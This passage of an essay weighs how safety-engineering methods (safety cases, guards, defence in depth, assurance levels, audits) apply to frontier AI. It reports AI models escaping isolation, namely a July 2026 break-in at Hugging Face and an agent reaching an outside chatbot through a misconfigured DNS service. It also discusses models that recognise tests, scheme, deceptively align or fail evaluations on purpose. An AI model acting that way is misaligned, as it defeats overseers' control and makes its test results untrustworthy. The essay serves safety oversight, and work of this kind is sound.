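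The method also separates what someone measured from the more useful claim they infer from it. A company might measure that its model refused all 1,000 harmful requests in a test, and infer that it will refuse such requests in service. An obvious defeater is that the model refused because it detected the test.

In Assurance 2.0, evaluators weigh evidence by how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. In a hypothetical example, a safe model passes a test 99% of the time and an unsafe one 10% of the time. An evaluator who starts out 50% confident that a model is safe should be about 91% confident after it passes. If unsafe models can recognise the test and pass it 90% of the time, a pass should raise the evaluator's confidence to only about 52%. More tests of the same kind would add little, since an unsafe model would probably pass those too.

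Someone still has to resolve each recorded doubt and determine what a model might do in a particular setting. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest choosing representative applications and taking each one through the traditional eight steps. For a model that answers patients' questions about their medicines, engineers could describe the patients and pharmacists, identify an overdose as a hazard, and require that no answer recommends more than the maximum dose, which gives the tests a definite purpose. The results would show little about the same model editing a bank's software, so the approach depends on how well the chosen applications represent its other uses.

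Nuclear engineers face a similar problem, since they cannot analyse every possible accident. They choose justified worst cases, such as the largest credible tsunami, and design the plant to withstand them. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend trying this for AI but admit that listing enough cases to cover the possibilities may be difficult.

### Guards and defence in depth

A guard can make a system safer even if nobody understands the model inside it. Engineers monitor a reactor core through a few measurements of temperature, pressure, flow and nuclear activity, and a protection system can act when these leave the safe range. In the medicines example, a short conventional program could compare every dose in the model's answers with a table of maximum doses. Developers can assure such a program thoroughly even though they cannot do the same for the model.

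This works when checking an answer is easier than producing it. A table of doses can't catch a model wrongly telling a patient that a chest pain is harmless, because a checker would need medical knowledge and an understanding of the conversation. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) acknowledge that for many general office tasks it is hard to specify a correct answer or check for one. The guard will then probably need AI too. Bloomfield and Rushby ask for AI checkers that are demonstrably more reliable than the systems they check, but demonstrating this for rare failures would require the same enormous tests.

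Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend defence in depth, several layers of protection arranged so that no single failure causes an accident. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 queries and a checker misses one dangerous answer in 1,000. If the checker's misses are independent of the model's mistakes, a dangerous answer gets through once in a million queries. If both learned from similar data, the checker might miss a tenth of the dangerous answers, and one would get through every 10,000 queries. Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that diverse components make a system more reliable, but warn that the gain is very difficult to quantify. A telecoms engineer interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) similarly wanted separate AI systems to produce the guardrails and the code they guard, much as companies separate testers from developers.

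AI agents are harder to guard against than most engineered systems because an agent, unlike a boiler, may act in ways that avoid detection. Developers now commonly use one language model to monitor another's actions, written reasoning or both. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

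This complicates Bloomfield and Rushby's more radical advice to stop trying to align AI models and concentrate on using AI safely. They consider it intractable to align models whose workings nobody understands. But if the guard is also an AI model, its developers have to make that model behave well. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves call improvements to models "welcome and necessary", though insufficient.

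They also want designers to plan for when the guards fail. A system should shut down safely or limit the damage, and its operators should be able to restore it. But some losses are permanent. Restarting a chatbot that has given away a secret doesn't make the secret confidential again.

### "Guaranteed safe AI"

Bloomfield and Rushby single out "guaranteed safe AI" as an exception to the weak methods they found elsewhere. The proposal, which David Dalrymple and colleagues set out in 2024, aims to give quantitative guarantees about an AI system's behaviour. It has three main components: a model of the world, a formal statement of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks the system against them. A proof has an advantage over testing because it can cover every condition within its assumptions, including those that testers would almost never encounter.

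Bloomfield and Rushby match the three components to only three of the eight steps: describing the environment, writing the safety requirements and verifying the system. They allow that the proposal may include the other steps implicitly. But they consider hazard analysis, requirements validation and the overall safety case the most important and failure-prone parts of the process, and they want developers to carry them out explicitly. If the developers of MCAS had left a faulty sensor out of their model of the world, a verifier could have proved the software safe in that model and the aircraft could still have crashed.

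## Frontier AI safety cases judged by safety engineers

Safety cases reached frontier AI in 2024, when Joshua Clymer and three co-authors proposed them as a way to justify deploying an advanced model. One of their reasons was that six British industries already used the method. Later that year, Buhl, Sett and colleagues argued in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that a developer should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. The UK AI Security Institute started a research programme on safety cases and helped write templates for them. One template is for arguing that a model lacks the ability to carry out a serious cyberattack. Another is for arguing that the controls around a model would stop it from causing harm even if it tried. Anthropic and Google DeepMind then added safety cases to their safety frameworks.

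### What OpenAI does now

OpenAI tightened its safeguards after a serious incident. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, its models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the new arrangements. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*, sets out the three stages through which a model passes:

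| Stage | Use of the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff use it for real work | Alignment, classifiers that block dangerous requests, and monitoring |
| External deployment | The public and other organisations use it | Alignment, classifiers, and investigation of misuse afterwards |

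Before a model moves to the next stage, reviewers assess the model and its safeguards. During research, OpenAI does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. It trains frontier models without an internet connection, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so.

The isolation has failed once since July. On 20 September, an agent in training used a misconfigured DNS service, which matches internet names to addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but stopping the job took two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers.

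Bloomfield and Rushby found no guards in the frameworks of 2024, so these layers are a real change. But a list of safeguards does not explain why they are enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

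### An argument that starts too late

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) of the University of York say they think AI researchers have borrowed the safety case without enough of the engineering behind it. They object mainly to when the argument is made. In much of the work they reviewed, a developer builds a model, tests it, and then argues that it is safe to release because the tests found nothing unacceptable. Clymer and his co-authors concentrated on deployment decisions and treated the decision to continue training as a separate use of their framework.

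An aerospace safety case begins during design, and much of its argument concerns design decisions that made physical harm less likely. Test results, such as what happens when a bird strikes a propeller, are only one step in the argument. For a frontier model, the equivalent design decisions might include what to remove from the training data, or whether to adopt a new architecture that performs better but makes more of the model's reasoning hard to see. The argument would then continue through testing, release and monitoring until the developer withdraws the model.

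A model's development history matters because models with identical test results can carry different risks. In a hypothetical example, two models each refuse all of 1,000 requests for help with a chemical weapon. One developer removed the relevant chemistry from the training data, while the other left it in and trained the model to refuse. A user who gets around the second model's refusals will find the knowledge still there.

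Feakins and colleagues acknowledge exceptions. Buhl and her co-authors briefly discussed the whole life of a system, and researchers at the UK AI Security Institute mentioned steps during development. However, the institute's researchers also proposed separate pieces such as a "pretraining safety case", which Feakins and colleagues think would hide how decisions at one stage affect another. The institute's researchers implied that arguments about a developer's organisation and culture matter only for less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues suggest that these arguments matter more for powerful and opaque models, because their developers depend more on staff to notice trouble and act on it.

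OpenAI's September guidelines, which came after the York critique, address part of it by covering training itself. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out its rules for complying with Californian and European law, is narrower. Its risk processes apply to models the company has released externally and to some it uses internally, where the concern is that a model might get around oversight.

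The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf is harsher than the York authors, who find the evaluation methods rigorous and want developers to use them within a fuller argument. According to the description of *The AI Safety Circus w/ Heidy Khlaaf*, an episode of the podcast Computer Says Kill, she accuses the AI industry of redefining and shrinking an established field, and of presenting meaningless benchmark statistics as proof of safety.

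### Evidence with no argument

The template for arguing that a model cannot carry out cyberattacks contains the claim that the system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" and supports it directly with evidence. Feakins and colleagues object that the template lacks an argument connecting the evidence to the claim.

Suppose a model failed all 50 hacking tasks in a test. To conclude that it poses no risk, the developer has to argue that the tasks represent the attacks that matter, that the testers gave the model good enough tools, and that it did not fail on purpose. The developer also has to explain why an expert working with the model would do no better than the model alone. Once the developer has written these steps down, a reviewer can challenge each one.

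Every safety case has to rest its lowest claims on evidence, as the York authors' own example does. The template's fault is that the gap between the evidence and the claim is too large. Test records can support "the model failed these 50 tasks" almost directly, but they fall far short of supporting a claim about every new kind of attack.

### The York sketch

Feakins and colleagues present their own basic safety argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram in which a main claim branches into smaller claims and ends in references to evidence. Their main claim is that the frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The diagram places two hazardous events below it: deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others, and the model having capabilities useful for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

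For each event, the developer argues that it has controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. The table illustrates one way to fill in those branches, mostly with techniques from the research the York authors cite.

| Stage | Deceptive alignment | Weapons knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Train the model to reason about safety rules before acting, and measure how often it still schemes | Filter dangerous material out of the training data |
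| Deployment | Use automated audits to look for deceptive behaviour | Block dangerous requests and answers with classifiers |
| After deployment | Monitor the model for signs of deception | Investigate successful attempts to get around the classifiers |

A developer would choose these controls through a risk assessment, in which it first tries to eliminate a hazard, then reduces what it cannot eliminate, and finally records the remaining risk and who accepts it. In the York authors' example, the training data are too vast for the developer to remove all weapons-related knowledge, so it trains the model on human feedback to refuse harmful requests. Because that training is imperfect, the developer adds a method that teaches the model to reason about its safety rules. The feedback training may also make the model more inclined to flatter its users, and a named person has to accept this side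 effect or spend more on reducing it.

For deceptive alignment, the York authors cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%. They treat this as an implicit argument about reducing risk, with the remaining scheming as the residual risk. But the figures come from tests, so a developer would also have to argue that the model did not improve merely because it recognised that it was being tested.

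The sketch covers only two of many hazardous events. The main claim would follow only if the developer had found all the others, which is the problem of validating requirements that Bloomfield and Rushby consider so important. The York authors see a related difficulty in deciding what counts as a hazard. Clymer and his co-authors set the threshold for catastrophe at billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, but it is unclear whether a model that has learned the wrong goal is a hazard only when the expected damage reaches this level. Aviation has an established scale from minor to catastrophic, but nobody has settled who should set one for frontier AI.

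Risk assessors usually combine the probability of a harm with its severity. Feakins and colleagues note that the severity of human extinction would appear to be infinite, so even a negligible probability would dominate the result. They suggest using a British rule that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", under which the person responsible may stop reducing it when the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But if the harm is infinite, no finite cost of reducing its probability is disproportionate, so somebody still has to decide on a limit.

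### Two kinds of level

Companies began publishing frameworks for severe risks in September 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and at the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen committed to do so. Many of these frameworks contain levels that look like aviation's design assurance levels but work differently.

A design assurance level reflects the severity of a failure, whereas a level in an AI company's framework depends on what the model can do and determines which safeguards the company must put in place. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model with a "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. If a model reaches "Critical" during development, OpenAI also requires safeguards at that stage, whether or not it plans to release the model.

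| | Design assurance level | Level in OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on | The worst effect of a failure in one function | The model's capability in a dangerous area |
| Determines | The evidence needed | The safeguards needed |
| Example | A gear warning whose failure could be catastrophic needs Level A evidence | A model that can attack well-protected computers unaided needs Critical safeguards |

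Hypothetical cases show the difference. A tiny network could need Level A if an aircraft depended on it, even though it would never reach a capability threshold. A model with Critical hacking skills would keep its level even if it were used only to write poems. Protection elsewhere in an aircraft can also lower the level that software needs. A guard around an AI model may lower the risk, but it doesn't make the model less capable.

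OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows the system in use. On 1 September 2026, the company announced that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them, all without human direction. This finding triggered stronger safeguards.

OpenAI may soon change the wording of these levels. It introduced the framework's current structure in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), but eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing a new version.

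Feakins and colleagues compare company levels with safety integrity levels, which other industries use much as aviation uses design assurance levels. They call company levels a "potential analogue" and note that integrity levels usually rest on industry standards, whereas the companies set their own levels under voluntary commitments. Shared standards for each hazard could make the companies' levels clearer. Feakins and colleagues also caution that engineers have long had reservations about integrity levels. Rushby, for example, has doubts about what aviation's levels achieve.

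### What a developer could trace

An aircraft developer can follow a requirement down to the code and tests that meet it. A frontier AI developer could keep a similar record of hazards, starting with the hazard log that safety engineers already use. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, add that each audit finding should state the conditions under which it is valid, and that it should lapse automatically when they no longer hold. An invented entry might look like this:

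| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The model gives a beginner usable instructions for making a nerve agent |
| Mitigations | Filtered training data, and a classifier that checks requests and answers |
| Evidence | Results from 5,000 attempts by chemists and security testers |
| Versions tested | Model 4.1 with classifier 12 |
| Valid until | Either version changes, or someone finds a new way around the classifier |

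The fourth row matters for AI because a company may update the model, the classifier, the hidden instructions and the available tools at different times, and a test of one combination may not apply to the next. If engineers replaced classifier 12, they could use this record to find which results to check again. OpenAI already does something similar between stages. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI re-examines warnings from internal use before a public release to see whether the underlying model's behaviour has changed.

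But the record links a hazard only to measures and tests, not to the model's weights, so it would not expose a dangerous ability that nobody asked for. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) write in *Catastrophic Liability* that the comparison with aviation software fails for unforeseen capabilities, dangers during development and unpredictable uses.

The York authors cite research suggesting that interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, could inform a safety case. Interpretability might provide evidence about particular behaviours, but traceability in DO-178C's sense would also require explaining everything else in the model.

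### Do safety cases distort judgement?

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI, doubts that companies should concentrate on safety cases. In *Focus transparency on risk reports not safety cases*, Greenblatt (2025) worries that researchers who set out to argue that a model is safe will judge the evidence less well. He thinks commercial pressure would make this worse, because a company would very likely carry on even if it could not make a good case.

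He would rather see companies publish risk reports that collect the evidence for and against danger, including security incidents, cases of misbehaviour, broken commitments and the views of employees. Experts without a conflict of interest would review the report and check what the company had removed before publication. Ideally, independent people with the same access as employees would write the report.

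Greenblatt raises a serious objection to his own proposal. Unlike a safety case, a risk report may not put the burden of proof on the developer. If evidence is scarce, saying that the company cannot show its system is safe sounds like a reason to stop, while saying that nobody has found compelling evidence of danger sounds like permission to continue. Greenblatt agrees that developers should bear the burden, but he expects them to write bad safety cases and doubts that pointing out the flaws would lead to strong action.

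Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case already gathers evidence about risk throughout development. They see Greenblatt's complaint as a version of an old one among safety engineers, who use "paper safety" for documents that merely approve a decision already made. They are right, but their reply leaves much of his objection unanswered. The worthless safety case for the Nimrod aircraft came from an industry with long experience of safety cases. AI companies have less experience and face strong competition, so Greenblatt's prediction is at least plausible.

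The two approaches can also work together. Greenblatt suggests that a developer might include a safety case in its risk report, where others can criticise it. Clymer and his co-authors proposed that reviewers read a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. The York authors object that British defence authorities rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. An opposing argument may still be useful despite that history, and Bloomfield and Rushby's defeaters serve much the same purpose.

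*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the third version of the company's safety policy, finds some risks conspicuously missing from Anthropic's first risk report, which ran to 104 pages. The commentary asks for a section explaining why the company did not consider them, a question that a hazard analysis is supposed to address.

### When testing stops, and what proof can add

Dillon Bowen and three co-authors raised a different objection in 2025, arguing that companies should report tests of a model before and after adding safeguards. As the York authors quote them, they read a 1997 British defence standard as requiring only "a single compelling safety case", after which "testing can stop". Under that reading, a company could show that its model refuses dangerous requests without reporting what it would do without those refusals.

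Feakins and colleagues call this reading questionable. British defence rules require attention to a system throughout its life, and engineers keep reassessing military equipment until it leaves service. Feakins and colleagues accept that Bowen and his co-authors may have formed their impression from AI safety cases, which often focus on release. Engineers have also complained about safety cases that become "shelf-ware", so the danger Bowen and his co-authors describe exists in practice even if the rules forbid it.

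The York authors expect formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a system meets a specification, to struggle with large general-purpose networks, because there are long-standing concerns about their practicality even for much simpler software. Advocates of guaranteed safe AI could answer that a proof need not cover the whole network. A developer might instead prove that a small program between the model and the internet blocks every unapproved connection. Better tools for finding proofs would help with larger systems, but the developer would still have to write a specification, and a rule such as "never help anyone to build a weapon" is much harder to state exactly than "block every connection not on this list".

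### Who checks the argument

A company benefits most from a weak safety argument when outsiders can't examine it. Kierans and colleagues draw on aviation's documentation and traceability requirements, which let authorities audit software and hold developers responsible. They argue that such requirements have helped innovation by making legal liability more predictable. Rushby, however, complains that standards can hold back new methods, which suggests that such requirements can also hinder innovation.

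Kierans and colleagues also think voluntary AI standards may already matter in American courts. In a 1932 case, a court found a tugboat's owners at fault for not carrying a working radio, even though most tugs lacked one. By the same reasoning, a court could find an AI company negligent for keeping poor safety records, even if its competitors' records were just as bad.

Aviation may also have had better incentives for safety than frontier AI has. Gupta (2020), in *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI*, summarises a Berkeley report by Will Hunt that describes a gentle race to the top in aviation's safety standards. Brundage and colleagues point out that far fewer people would fly if flying were not safe. Kierans and colleagues, however, think competition pushes AI companies to put greater capability ahead of thorough safety work.

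Aviation's safety checks have also failed. Brundage and colleagues report that the FAA had delegated so much authority that Boeing certified 96% of the parts for the 737 MAX. Some Boeing employees were supposed to represent the FAA's interests, but in internal surveys 39% perceived undue pressure from managers and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. After two 737 MAX crashes, Congress limited self-certification and strengthened whistleblower protections.

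Brundage and colleagues conclude that AI auditors must be independent and should examine a company's safety arguments as well as its test results. They propose four levels of assurance, based on how much outsiders can rely on an audit. The first matches the best practice of January 2026. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's statements. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to audit at the third or fourth level. In January 2026, outside evaluators still depended on the goodwill of the companies they assessed.

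An airliner needs a certificate before it can carry passengers, so an aviation authority can keep it on the ground by refusing to accept the evidence. AI evaluators usually lack this power. In OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

According to 日本時事新聞, third parties test OpenAI's most capable models before release, and Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published their own reports on the July break-in. Such reports can expose a bad argument, but under the framework the company makes the decision. OpenAI has called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do, and it supports two California bills that would set up independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors.
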